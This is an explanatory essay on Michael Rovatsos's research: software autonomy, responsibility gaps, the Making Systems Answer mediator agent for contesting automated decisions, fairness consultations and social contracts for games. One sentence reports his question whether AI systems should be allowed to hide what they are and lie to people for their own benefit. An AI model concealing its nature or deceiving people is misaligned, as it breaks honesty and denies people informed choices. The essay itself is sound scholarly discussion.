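# Michael Rovatsos on responsible autonomy and the accountability of AI systems

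## Rovatsos's work and his idea of autonomy

Michael Rovatsos is Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. His field is multi-agent systems, in which several independent actors, human or software, pursue their own aims while affecting one another. Examples include trading programs on a stock exchange and the buyers and sellers in an online marketplace. Since about 2014 he has worked mainly on ethical AI, which for him covers how designers can make automated systems fair and open, and what organisations owe to people harmed by automated decisions.

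### From software agents to ethical AI

Rovatsos says he started in AI in 1999, while writing his undergraduate thesis at the University of Saarbrücken. He spent a year as a software engineer at a start-up in Frankfurt, then did a doctorate at the Technical University of Munich on how software agents can learn to communicate effectively. He became a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh in 2004 and a professor there in 2019.

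Describing his turn to ethics on his university profile, Rovatsos calls much of the debate about the ethical risks of AI "rather speculative" and says he prefers to work on the concrete mechanisms inside AI-driven systems. In a multi-agent system, he writes, this mostly means finding out what users and other affected people think, then translating their views into constraints that an algorithm has to respect. This engineering approach to ethics assumes that people's views will keep their meaning when they are turned into constraints.

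From January 2018 to July 2023 he also directed the Bayes Centre, the university's innovation hub for data science and AI. Between 2020 and 2022 he coordinated the university's AI strategy as a deputy vice principal, and from 2023 to 2025 he led its adoption of AI in research, teaching and operations. He is now Dean of Research and Innovation for the College of Science and Engineering. He sits on the Scottish Government's Tech Council, on the board of The Data Lab, a Scottish innovation centre for data and AI, and on the university's advisory board for AI and data ethics.

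Rovatsos spends part of his working week promoting AI and part studying its harms. For example, according to his CV, he co-directed a £2 million centre for "purpose-driven banking", a partnership between the university and NatWest Group, from June 2023 to December 2024. Until April 2024 he was also supervising a doctoral thesis on fairness and bias in credit decisions. This double role gives him a close view of the organisations that use AI systems, but also a stake in their using more of them, which is relevant when he discusses regulation.

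The public record of his views is uneven. His CV, which runs to early 2025, lists about 120 talks, tutorials, panels and public events, most with only a title or a line of description. The title of his October 2018 talk in Nicosia, "Towards Ethical AI (no more AI ethics, please)", sounds like a position but doesn't reveal the argument. He gives his own views in interviews, in written statements about his work and in the few papers he wrote alone.

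Most of his research is joint work, and co-authorship is weaker evidence of what he thinks than sole authorship. A co-author endorses a paper's main claims but may not have written, or even much liked, any particular sentence. The strength of this evidence varies by paper. Matthias Nickles, Rovatsos and Gerhard Weiß wrote *A Schema for Specifying Computational Autonomy* (2002), and Rovatsos's CV lists it among his own conference presentations. *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023) has seven authors, with Dilara Keküllüoğlu listed first, Rovatsos last and the philosopher Shannon Vallor in between.

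### Why nobody can simply give the orders

In an undated statement from his years at the Bayes Centre, Rovatsos's everyday examples include drivers on ridesharing and food delivery platforms. A driver wants well-paid trips close by, a passenger wants a cheap ride now, and the company wants its commission. Each acts for their own reasons, and each choice changes the others' options. Rovatsos writes that methods from his field are for situations where "it is not possible to control the whole system centrally".

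In *Multiagent Systems for Social Computation*, Rovatsos (2014) sets out a simple model that helps explain why central control is difficult when people are involved. People and machines carry out a task as a chain of steps, f₁, f₂ and so on, each passing its result to the next. Every participant has a set of inputs they are able or willing to handle, and the chain works only if each result falls inside the next participant's set. An engineer may be able to write down that set for a program, but nobody can do so for a driver deciding whether to take one more trip at midnight. An operator also often cannot verify that people did their part properly, especially when the work is physical or the result is an opinion. A central controller would therefore be giving orders without knowing which ones people will follow, and often without being able to check whether they did.

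Hrnčíř and Rovatsos (2013), in *Applying Strategic Multiagent Planning to Real-World Travel Sharing Problems*, met the difficulty with real data. They wanted to plan shared train and coach journeys across the United Kingdom, a network of 4,055 stops and 240,590 timetabled connections. A direct attempt to plan centrally for just two travellers, using the Orkney ferries and the trains between Edinburgh and Aberdeen, took a day to compute. Such a planner also minimises the group's total cost and ignores individual preferences, so it may send one traveller on a detour that saves money for everyone else, and that traveller will decline and go alone.

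Their program instead starts by finding a route for each traveller separately. Then it takes the travellers one at a time, holds everybody else's route fixed, and gives traveller *i* the plan π with the lowest personal cost C*ᵢ*(π). It keeps going round the group until the cost of the joint plan stops changing. At that point no traveller can do better by changing their own route alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The program looks for actual trains and coaches to fit the plan only after this, and sometimes it finds none.

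The method assumes that sharing a leg costs less than travelling it alone, which Hrnčíř and Rovatsos admit may not hold on many public transport systems. A limit that matters more for ethics is that a stable plan need not be a good one, since the result depends on the routes the travellers started from. People may stay in a wasteful or unfair arrangement because nobody can improve on it alone.

If giving orders does not work, the designer has to change the conditions under which people choose. Rovatsos concludes that the question becomes one of "designing the rules of engagement, incentives, and mechanisms" that let agents with conflicting aims work together. He compares part of this to asking taxpayers to design their own tax system, except that some participants are selfish or malicious and will "game" any rule that rewards them for it. In the 2014 paper he insists that an incentive can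 be judged only by how real users respond to it, and he wants researchers to rely less on models that assume rational people with known preferences.

The ridesharing case does not quite fit this picture. A company cannot make a driver want a trip, but it can set the fares, decide who sees which request and close an account. Whoever writes the rules therefore holds a good deal of central power and should be accountable for it. In 2014 Rovatsos mentioned accountability only briefly, in a list of issues ranging from privacy to governance.

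### Autonomy as something a designer grants

He had been writing rules for independent software long before that. In the 2002 paper, Nickles and colleagues call a software agent autonomous if it has a choice of actions and acts under its own control within the bounds of its design objectives. Developers want such software where they cannot foresee every situation, as in logistics or telecommunications. But they can specify an agent's behaviour so rigidly that it lacks the freedom they built it for, or so loosely that it has choices nobody needed. Nickles and colleagues try to make developers state exactly how much freedom they mean to grant.

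The schema goes by the name RNS, for roles, norms and sanctions. A role is a collection of activities, and an agent may hold several roles at once. To each activity the developer attaches norms (permissions, obligations and prohibitions), and to each norm, if wanted, a reward or a punishment. Some norms always apply. Others take effect only when the holder of some role makes a request. One of the paper's examples is the activity "deliver" in the role of a US supplier:

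| The supplier… | When | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| may deliver | always | none |
| must deliver | any agent requests a delivery of up to 100 units | a supplier that fails to deliver loses the role |
| must not deliver steel | the assembly manager requests that it not do so | a supplier that delivers anyway pays a fine |

The assembly manager is also an agent with norms. In the paper's example, the manager may issue the ban only for steel with a poor rating. In a variant, a member of the board of directors can oblige the manager to issue it, with a reprimand if the manager refuses. A developer can thus specify a whole chain of command, including who may ask what of whom and what happens if they refuse.

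None of this forces an agent to comply. Nickles and colleagues hold that autonomy includes the freedom to break norms, so they put sanctions into the schema. This applies the idea from the travel case to software.

The three acknowledge two gaps in the schema. It cannot record standing relations between roles, such as superior and subordinate, which makes a large system hard to survey. It also doesn't help find norms that conflict. For example, if an order for 50 units of steel reaches the supplier after the manager's ban, the supplier must deliver because the order is under 100 units, and must not deliver because it is steel. The paper works through examples but includes no trial in a running system. The three mention law only once, in a clause suggesting that the schema might help to clarify legal liability when agents act on behalf of human users. That remark is too modest to build much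 on. Still, a fine means little to a program, and RNS has no entry for the person or firm that would have to pay it.

Nickles, Rovatsos and Weiss also edited *Agents and Computational Autonomy* (2004), a volume from a workshop they held in Melbourne in 2003. In it, they contrast traditional software, whose behaviour a programmer or user fully determines, with autonomous agents, which decide "at least to some extent" for themselves. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees, and someone chooses how much of it an agent has.

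### The basic terms, on one refused loan

Suppose a bank's software scores a woman as a bad risk and refuses her a loan because her credit file lists somebody else's debt.

The software is an *autonomous system* if it takes such decisions without a person directing each one. People have used the term more loosely since 2004. The University of Southampton, in *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020), includes automated software, drones and self-driving cars, and requires "little or no human control". The research programme it announced later funded Making Systems Answer, a project on answerability in which Rovatsos was a co-investigator. Under the broad definition above, a bank that applies a fixed scoring formula without a clerk has an autonomous system, but by the standard of the 2004 volume this is ordinary software because a programmer settled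 every outcome in advance.

The software was only one cause of the refusal. A lender supplied the false entry, a credit agency passed it on, another firm perhaps built the scoring model, and the bank chose to rely on all of them. Together they form a *sociotechnical system*: the people, organisations and machines that jointly produce a decision. Some definitions of autonomous systems already include people, such as the one in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, 2022). This wider view matters because, as Kudina and van de Poel (2024) argue in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, a designer should ask how a technology will work in its surroundings as well as how effectively it meets its goals. Even a sound scoring model can wrongly refuse the woman if it is given a false entry.

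A *responsibility gap* occurs when people expect someone to be responsible for what a machine did, but no one clearly is. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that we can fairly hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for it as long as it works to specification, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. This division breaks down when a machine keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor anyone else could have predicted this.

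The woman's case is different because no one lacked control in Matthias's strict sense. Somebody put the wrong debt in her file, or failed to check it, and she cannot find out who. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues use the term more loosely than Matthias, for cases where society demands accountability but there is no clearly identifiable agent to hold responsible. Her case fits that description. This kind of gap is also more hopeful, because better records and procedures could close it, whereas Matthias thought that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close his.

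*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines *accountability* as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If a financial regulator calls the bank in over its lending software and can fine it, the bank is accountable to the regulator, even if the woman never hears about it.

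*Explainability* is the degree to which people can understand the reasons for a system's output. If the bank can show the applicant that one recorded debt put her score below the cutoff, its software is explainable on this point. She may need more than that to understand the refusal. In *Trust in Transparency*, a qualitative study of how people use explanations from AI loan systems, Sunny (2025) found that the systems failed to supply context and that technical transparency alone was not enough. Even a clear explanation may still leave her without the loan.

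*Answerability* is the duty and the capacity to give the people affected what the organisation owes them. Writers do not always distinguish it from accountability, and *Accountability in artificial intelligence* defines accountability in terms of answerability. In practice, the two differ in whom the bank has to respond to. Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues (2023), including Rovatsos, describe attention shifting from explainable systems to the people who are vulnerable to what those systems do, in their project poster *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*. Telling the woman why she was refused would be a start. The bank would also have to remove the false debt from its calculation and decide again, and it might owe her an apology, or compensation if the delay made her lose the house.

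## Who answers when an automated decision harms someone

A woman with someone else's debt on her credit file wants the mistake corrected, but the bank, the credit agency and the firm that built the scoring model can each send her to one of the others. The University of Edinburgh's *Making Systems Answer* project worked on situations like hers from January 2022 to October 2024. Shannon Vallor led its team from philosophy, law and informatics. According to the university's *Informatics researchers to help make autonomous systems more responsible* (2021), Rovatsos and fellow computer scientist Nadin Kokciyan worked on the strand that would develop new techniques and tools.

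Rovatsos co-authored the argument that follows, but he credits its central idea and most of its philosophy to colleagues from the humanities and social sciences. In *Making Systems Answer*, an undated University of Edinburgh feature about the project, he says that they "came up with new ideas" for filling responsibility gaps, and that answerability was "genuinely novel in the computing and AI fields".

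### Why someone owes an answer when nobody is clearly to blame

Keküllüoğlu and colleagues describe modern sociotechnical systems as having many human and machine parts that depend on one another and on outsiders. People can see what each part produces but often not how it produced it. When such a system harms someone, people trying to find who is at fault may go through several organisations without identifying anyone in particular.

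The project's researchers reject the idea that harm from an automated decision is just bad luck, and they do so by looking at how people treat each other. Hatherall and colleagues point out that humans often don't understand or control the causes of their own behaviour either, yet they routinely repair the damage by talking to those they have affected, even when they have no good explanation to give. Someone who snaps at a friend may have no idea why, but the friend still expects an apology. If people can owe each other answers without understanding why they acted as they did, an organisation still owes answers when its software is opaque.

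This step in the argument is the most interesting and needs the most support. The person who apologises to the friend is the one who snapped, whereas whoever apologises for a hospital or a bank may never have touched the software. Hatherall and colleagues respond that answering can cultivate responsibility even while it is uncertain who is morally responsible. Their idea seems to be that an organisation that regularly has to answer for its systems will get better at noticing what they do to people. This prediction is plausible, but it needs evidence from organisations that have tried it. They themselves say it is unclear how far a system can be answerable when human control is diffuse and the software cannot take part in a moral conversation.

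The project's researchers also argue that explaining a harm does not repair it. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people feel better informed about a decision, and other research in which people valued the chance to supply new information and have the result changed. Hatherall and colleagues therefore count explanations, justifications, excuses, apologies, restitution, reforms, promises and penalties as ways of answering for a harm.

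The project therefore concludes that designers have to build the whole system of people and machines so that it can answer for its decisions. If an organisation waits until someone complains, it may find that nobody knows who is qualified to reply or who has the authority to change the decision.

### Kathryn and the mediator agent

Keküllüoğlu and colleagues work through a real case from a 2021 article in *Wired*. Kathryn has endometriosis, a chronic and often very painful condition, and was receiving opioids during a hospital stay. A member of staff then told her, without further explanation, that she would get no more. She later discovered that the opioid prescriptions for her sick dogs were listed under her name.

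The hospital used software that calculates a patient's risk of opioid addiction from features such as the patient's number of prescriptions, providers and pharmacies. The dogs' medicine raised Kathryn's score. The hospital had bought the software from another company, which got its data from the state, pharmacies and other healthcare providers. Kathryn had no way to hold any of them accountable.

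The proposed solution is a mediator agent, a program that passes questions, answers and offers of remedy between the harmed person and the organisation responsible. The hospital would run it as a chatbot that Kathryn would talk to.

The program begins the conversation by giving its reasons for the decision and checking its information about Kathryn, and she can dispute any of it. If it has no reason to give, it looks in the organisation's other databases or contacts a member of staff, perhaps even the developers of the scoring software. It finds the right person in a list of roles and their holders that the organisation supplies. These roles resemble those in the 2002 schema by Nickles, Rovatsos and Weiß, though Keküllüoğlu and colleagues do not mention it.

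If Kathryn asks the hospital to change the decision, the conversation moves to what the paper calls an action update. Someone checks the disputed information, and if the hospital changes its decision, the program returns to the explanation stage for the new decision. Sometimes a change would no longer help, for example when a bank has failed to spot a fraud and the money is gone. The organisation may also decide that a change would cost too much. In either case, the conversation skips ahead to the remedy.

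A remedy might be money, a promise to change the algorithm so that it does not harm others in the same way, or a combination. The program can make an offer for Kathryn to accept or reject, or the two sides can negotiate. If she rejects the offer, the program brings in the hospital's staff. She can also ask for a human at any stage.

Keküllüoğlu and colleagues write that the user and the organisation's representatives decide together whether to change the decision, and that the program only helps them talk. But they let the organisation refuse on grounds of cost, and they give the user no matching power. In Kathryn's case, this means the hospital decides whether she gets her medication, though she can keep asking.

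The team built a prototype with Rasa, an open-source Python library for chatbots. A developer defines intents, which are things a user might want to say, and links each to an action. For example, "why did you stop my treatment?" leads to the stored reason, and "this information is wrong" leads to an action that deals with the error. The developer also writes rules and sample conversations from which the chatbot learns what to do next.

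In the example conversation, the chatbot greets Kathryn, suggests questions and answers the ones she picks. When she says the prescriptions are wrong, it connects her to a human representative. The hospital verifies the mistake and restarts her treatment, and she accepts the remedy it offers.

This shows that the three stages can be programmed as one conversation. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues report no trial with users, and they list simulations with different kinds of users and harms, and workshops with companies, as next steps. Their example also simplifies the case by assuming that everyone already knows that Kathryn is a patient and that an autonomous system was behind the decision. The hospital is cooperative, too. Nobody corrects the false entry at its source, so the next hospital that looks Kathryn up could get the same score.

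In his CV, Rovatsos lists a later demonstration paper, *Answerable Sociotechnical Systems*, which he wrote with Keküllüoğlu and Kokciyan for the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in October 2024. In 2025 all seven project members published a handbook for organisations that use autonomous systems.

### What people wanted from an answer

The project also asked people what answers they would need. Hatherall and colleagues describe 12 scoping conversations and 13 interviews with people such as clinicians, data scientists, auditors and policy advisers, followed by four focus groups of eight people each. Three of the groups covered health, finance and government, and the fourth was for members of the public. The groups discussed examples from the three fields.

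Louise Hatherall and Nayha Sethi, the project's socio-legal researchers, published an analysis of four focus groups, almost certainly the same four, in *Exploring expert and public perceptions of answerability* (2025). Rovatsos is not an author, so the findings are evidence about his project's proposal but not statements of his views.

Hatherall and Sethi found that answerability helps in some contexts. To trust a system, people often needed answers about what it would do in future and how the organisation's values were built into it. In the example conversation, Kathryn asks mainly about a decision the hospital has already made, but she might reasonably also ask whether the same thing will happen at her next appointment.

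Members of the public and professionals also differed over what counts as a harm when organisations use autonomous systems. The study included perhaps eight members of the public, too few to measure the size of that difference reliably. But the difference matters for the mediator agent, because members of the public usually make the complaints and professionals usually decide them. Suppose a patient complains that the software made her feel like a suspect, and the hospital counts only the missed doses as harm. Even if the agent conveys her complaint perfectly, she will get no remedy for it. Participants were also unclear about what UK regulators expect, so an organisation could not simply look up which harms count.

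Hatherall and colleagues had found earlier, and more tentatively, that people were willing to accept answers from a system in low-stakes contexts, provided that the answers were accurate, concise and open to further questions. Losing pain relief in hospital is not low-stakes. In health, people also cared more about what the researchers call relational answers, such as whether their own clinician often uses the system and whether patients like them rely on it. A program could look up some of this, but the findings favour handing a case like Kathryn's to a person early.

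### Whether there is a gap to fill

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that the problem the project set out to solve exists. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he opposes both the pessimists, who want to scale back or halt AI because nobody can be responsible for it, and the optimists, who think they can bridge the gap. Both assume that technology has created a gap. Tigard sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies.

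Keküllüoğlu and colleagues cite Tigard alongside Matthias when they define responsibility gaps, but don't mention that Tigard denies such gaps exist. Still, the project's position is closer to Tigard's than its vocabulary suggests. Hatherall and colleagues say that these gaps are not unique to autonomous systems and that people bridge them all the time, which is close to saying that people can deal with them through ordinary moral practice.

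In Kathryn's case, Tigard seems to be right. The hospital chose to buy the score and act on it, so it was responsible to her from the start. She lacked a way to make it respond, and she would need one whether or not philosophers call her situation a gap. The word still matters in practice, because a hospital told that nobody is clearly responsible may readily accept that.

### A complaints channel that the hospital controls

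A more practical worry is that an organisation could use its own mediator agent to deflect complaints. The hospital would decide what information the agent holds, which staff it can contact and what it may offer. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues want to speed up complaints and spare organisations from answering every question individually, but a hospital can also get through complaints faster by making people give up.

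*Voice Assistants' Accountability through Explanatory Dialogues* (Alizadeh, Tolmie and colleagues, 2024) suggests how this could happen even without bad intentions. The study followed 19 households for 19 months as they used a feature that lets people ask Amazon's Alexa why it did something. Alexa often gave a single reply that ignored the context. Over time, people turned to workarounds such as switching the device off instead of trying to find out what had gone wrong. Using a voice assistant at home is very different from making a hospital complaint, but Kathryn has fewer workarounds than these households did.

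Her right to ask for a human is a safeguard, but its value depends on whether the person who answers has the time and authority to question Kathryn's score. A representative with little of either could only read it to her again. In *What do we need to better understand government use of AI?* (2026), the British civic technology charity mySociety raises a related concern about government, that a tool's good results in a controlled test may not carry over to offices where staff are too busy to check its output or lack the power to challenge it.

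Kathryn can question the hospital, but the mediator agent gives her no way to impose the consequences that are part of accountability in Bovens's sense. The framework also includes no outside body she could appeal to and no deadline for a reply. An independent ombudsman with access to the record of every conversation would help, as would publishing how many complaints end in a changed decision.

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) proposes instead that the AI system itself assess people's objections and revise its decision-making when one succeeds. If Kathryn's objection led the scoring software to stop counting veterinary prescriptions, other pet owners would benefit too. The disadvantage is that she would be arguing with the system that had misjudged her. The mediator agent leaves the decision with people, who can phone the vet, though they may be no more sympathetic.

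### What data protection law would have given her

Keküllüoğlu and colleagues also appeal to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 15 entitles people to know that an organisation is using automated decision-making and to receive meaningful information about the logic involved. European data protection authorities take this to include enough information to understand the reasons for the decision. Article 22 gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to contest an automated decision and have a human intervene.

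Article 22 covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect someone similarly seriously. Stopping a patient's pain relief is surely serious enough. But if a doctor looked at Kathryn's score and then decided, the hospital could argue that the decision was not solely automated. Article 15 guarantees information about the logic behind a decision only if Article 22 covers it, so the same argument could weaken both rights.

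The EU's Court of Justice made this argument harder to use in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on the score in deciding. Under that ruling, a European patient in Kathryn's position would have a reasonable case against the company that calculated her risk.

Kathryn was a patient in the United States. The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU, and to others that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so it almost certainly did not protect her. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues do not apply the two articles to her case.

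Even in Europe, she might have got further with Article 16, which they do not mention. It gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, whether a human or a machine made the decision. It would cover the false entry, which the example conversation does not address. But neither Article 16 nor Article 22 obliges a hospital to apologise or resume a particular treatment. The mediator agent is meant to help with what the law does not require, so it depends heavily on the organisation's goodwill.

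### Software agents that give and demand accounts

In the project's design, the program relays messages and people give the answers. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask instead what it would take for software agents to be accountable to one another and to people. They deliberately don't address how organisations should be accountable for developing and deploying AI. Their question belongs to Rovatsos's original field, multi-agent systems.

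Their three phases of accountability (account, debate and judgement) are close to Bovens's definition, but they add that the judgement may bring a remedy. An agent that expects to go through this process should record the state of the world at each decision, the options it considered, why it chose one of them and what happened. It would also need to choose which parts of this record to present, because few people could make sense of all of it.

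The main example is a fictional earthquake. A robot carrying supplies gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle missing from its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and the condition of wounded people gets much worse. The human operator asks the delivery robot why it did not request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allow this only when its map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum age to one hour, sends urgent supplies by drone and postpones maintenance so that the mapping drones can fly more often.

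A few days later, several drones stop working because of the missed maintenance. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator never consulted a technician. The humans in this system are therefore also accountable, and fixing one failure can cause another.

In the scenario, the mediator agent could have shown Kathryn the dogs' prescriptions at once if her hospital and its suppliers had kept a comparable record of how they arrived at her score. However, Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda, not a working system. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks for which it could face a sanction, but this works only if its designers have given it goals that a sanction can affect.

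They also list four kinds of remedy from work on public services: correcting the error, punishing those responsible, compensating the victim and guaranteeing that the error will not happen again. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues provide for all except punishment. That omission makes sense for a chatbot that a hospital runs itself, since few hospitals would install one that could penalize them.

The largest difference is in who can demand an account. In the earthquake example, the operator and the supervisor demand accounts to improve the system. The wounded people receive their supplies, but nobody tells them why the delivery was late or asks what they are owed. Making Systems Answer would give them the strongest claim to an answer.

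## Building fairness and transparency into algorithms

The mediator agent starts work after a decision has hurt someone. In his other main line of ethical research, Rovatsos tries to improve the decision itself by turning people's views into what he calls "concrete constraints and optimisation criteria" for algorithms. A constraint rules some outcomes out, and an optimisation criterion ranks those that remain. If a ridesharing company learns that its drivers hate long unpaid trips to a pickup, it could add a constraint that forbids any match needing more than ten minutes of unpaid driving. Or it could use an optimisation criterion that minimises total unpaid driving, though one driver could still end up doing most of it.

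Rovatsos's CV lists two more talks from 2019 with titles like the Nicosia talk's: "From AI ethics to ethical AI" at the Alan Turing Institute in London, and "Toward Ethical AI (not more AI ethics)" in Münster. His papers on fairness, nearly all co-written, show what the approach involves.

### Five ways to hand out coursework

UnBias, a project of the universities of Nottingham, Oxford and Edinburgh that ran from 2016 to 2018, tried out the first step, asking people what they value. Rovatsos is the third of ten authors on its main study of this kind, *It would be pretty immoral to choose a random algorithm* (Webb, Patel and colleagues, 2019). The study used a real case in which 34 students each needed a different coursework topic from a list of 34. Every student had rated the topics from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). The team wrote five algorithms to assign the topics and ran them on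 these ratings.

| Algorithm | What it does | Total happiness | Total distance | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | minimises distance, but keeps at least 70% of the highest possible total happiness | 168 | 252 | 4 |
| A2 | makes the least happy student as happy as possible, with the same 70% guarantee | 185 | 1,454 | 4 |
| A3 | maximises total happiness | 213 | 994 | 4 |
| A4 | makes the least happy student as happy as possible | 178 | 1,452 | 4 |
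| A5 | minimises distance | 136 | 132 | 3 |

Distance measures inequality. A student's distance is the sum of the differences between their happiness and every other student's, and the total distance is the sum over all students. Webb and colleagues give the two totals. If each algorithm worked as intended, the lowest ratings can be calculated from these totals, because every rating is a whole number.

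The 39 participants fell into four groups: computer science undergraduates, computer science researchers, people with postgraduate experience in social science or law, and working professionals. They first saw only the results, chose their most and least preferred algorithms, and argued about them for 10 to 20 minutes. Then they read how each algorithm worked and chose again. They could choose more than one algorithm.

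A3 was chosen most often, 27 times in the first round and 24 in the second, but almost half of all choices went to the other algorithms. In the second round, more people liked algorithms that balance two criteria. Webb and colleagues can't tell whether the explanations or the discussion changed participants' minds, and none of the numerical results were statistically significant. In an earlier pilot of the same task, UnBias (2017) also found that students disagreed, and that their preferences depended on whether they knew the criteria.

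Nearly all the participants defended their choice as the fair one, but they meant different things by fairness. One called A5 unjust because it left somebody unhappy. Another said A1 was "just kind of equal", which did not make it the best result. Others thought that a student might not deserve a better topic, or that suitability for the topic mattered more than happiness. Participants also kept asking for context before they judged an algorithm, such as whether a low rating meant that a student would be a bit bored or would fail the class.

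Webb and colleagues suggest that people who chose A3 may have valued overall satisfaction most, but the last column of the table makes this doubtful. A3 produced more total happiness and less inequality than A2 and A4, and the least happy student was equally happy under all three. Someone who cared only about the worst-off student therefore had no reason to reject A3. A harder test would use ratings where the highest total leaves one student miserable.

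The study also shows how much depends on who sets up the consultation. Thirty of the 39 participants were not undergraduates and could never have received one of the topics. All were fairly well educated, yet one called the technical descriptions "a bit like gibberish". The researchers wrote the list of algorithms, so the participant who cared about suitability had no option to vote for. A company that consults its users would also control the list and would have a stronger incentive to use that control.

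When people disagree about which algorithm is fair, someone still has to choose one. A majority vote would select A3 but would not show the minority that it is fair. Webb and colleagues think people may at least be able to agree on which algorithms are definitely unfair. That would suit Rovatsos's approach quite well, because a designer could turn shared objections into constraints and leave the choice among the remaining options open to debate. Webb and colleagues also conclude that regulators should set requirements for each area of use, since an algorithm that is fair for coursework may not be fair elsewhere.

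### Do explanations make people trust a system?

ReEnTrust, which ran from December 2018 to May 2021, built tools to resolve conflicts between online platforms and their users. One of its studies, *Understanding User Perceptions of Trustworthiness in E-recruitment Systems*, tested the effect of adding explanations to a recruitment website. In August 2020, Ogunniye, Legastelois, Rovatsos and colleagues asked 110 people to rate the recruitment websites they had used. The participants then tried and rated a prototype named Algorithm Playground, which ranked three fictional applicants with three different algorithms and explained each ranking. For example, one algorithm gave most weight to work experience and then to education.

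On a five-point scale, participants rated the prototype higher on average than existing websites for fairness (4.15 against 3.63) and trustworthiness (4.13 against 3.81). The abstract also lists transparency among the improvements, but its rise from 3.82 to 3.98 was not statistically significant. The lack of a clear gain in transparency is odd for a study of explanations.

The comparison is also weak. Participants compared a short demonstration, in which nobody's job was at stake, with their memories of real websites, some of which had perhaps kept them from getting a job. No group tried the prototype without its explanations, so its simple design or novelty could account for some of the difference. About 83% said they understood what the algorithms were doing, but nobody tested whether they did. 81.8% agreed that the explanations increased their trust and 22.7% agreed that the explanations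 decreased it, so at least five people agreed with both statements.

Higher trust is good only if the system is trustworthy. A clear explanation might make people more comfortable with a ranking that is bad for them, and the study did not examine whether the rankings were fair.

In a short comment, *We may not cooperate with friendly machines*, Rovatsos (2019) writes that people are biased against AI systems in cooperative games even when these systems behave better than human partners. Telling people that they are dealing with a machine, one of the simplest forms of transparency, can therefore leave them worse off in these games. Rovatsos asks whether AI systems should ever be allowed to hide what they are and lie to people for their own benefit.

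### A contract for selfish agents

People who agree on a goal may still act against it when they would gain more by doing something else. In a statement about his theoretical work, Rovatsos asks what fair ways of sharing benefits would look like if they had to be ones that participants "agree to voluntarily". *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games* (Davoust and Rovatsos, 2020) gives a mathematical answer. In philosophy, a social contract is a set of rules that people would accept because life without rules is worse. The paper's version changes the payoffs of a game, which is any situation where each player's outcome depends on what everyone does.

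Suppose two delivery firms use software agents to route their vans through a narrow street. Each agent can wait its turn or push in. If both wait, each firm earns 3. If only one pushes in, its firm earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If both push in, they block the street and each firm earns 1. In this prisoner's dilemma, pushing in earns more whatever the other agent does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two selfish agents earn their firms 1 each when they could have earned 3 each.

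A social contract has to meet three conditions. Under the contract, selfish agents must reach an outcome as morally good as the best one in the original game. Every agent must expect to do at least as well as before, so that it will sign. And the contract may only redistribute what the game produces. Davoust and Rovatsos begin with social welfare, the sum of everyone's payoffs, as the moral goal.

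Their method starts from the agents' payoffs without a contract, which are 1 each, or 2 in total. If both wait, the total is 6, the highest possible, so cooperation creates a surplus of 6 − 2 = 4. The contract then gives each agent its no-contract payoff plus an equal share of the surplus, which is 1 + 4/2 = 3. For every other outcome, the contract scales this payment down in proportion to the total. If one agent pushes in, the total is 5, so each gets 3 × 5/6 = 2.5. If both push in, the total is 2, so each gets 3 × 2/6 = 1.

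| What the agents do | Before the contract | After the contract |
|---|---|---|
| both wait | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| one waits, the other pushes in | 0 and 5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| both push in | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

An agent that pushes past another still earns 5 on the street, but it now has to give half of that to the other agent. Waiting therefore earns more whatever the other agent does. It earns 3 rather than 2.5 if the other agent waits, and 2.5 rather than 1 if the other agent pushes in.

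Davoust and Rovatsos prove that such a contract exists for any game if the goal is social welfare and all agents can predict how they would play without it. But their recipe does not always work as they say. Suppose two firms earn 4 each when both wait and 3 each when both push in, and when only one pushes in, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. The recipe changes only the last case, where each firm now gets 2.5. A firm that expects the other to push in then does better by pushing in too, because it earns 3 rather than 2.5. A harsher penalty solves this. If the contract gives 3.5 of the 5 to the firm that waited and 1.5 to the one that pushed in, waiting is the better choice whatever the other firm does.

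### Where the contract breaks down

The method depends on measuring morality by the total payoff. Suppose a company can choose a pay scheme that gives it 10 and its driver 1, or one that gives each of them 4. It will choose the first, which also has the higher total. Someone who follows the philosopher John Rawls and wants the worst-off person to do as well as possible would choose the second. But no voluntary contract can give the driver more than 1, because the company won't sign for less than 10 and there is at most 11 to share.

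Davoust and Rovatsos prove that every moral goal that sometimes prefers a smaller total to a larger one will fail in some games. They also show that when players are wasting something, a contract can usually direct the surplus to whoever needs it most, but the improvement may be tiny. If a third scheme would raise the total from 11 to 11.10, a contract could lift the driver from 1 to 1.10, still far from 4.

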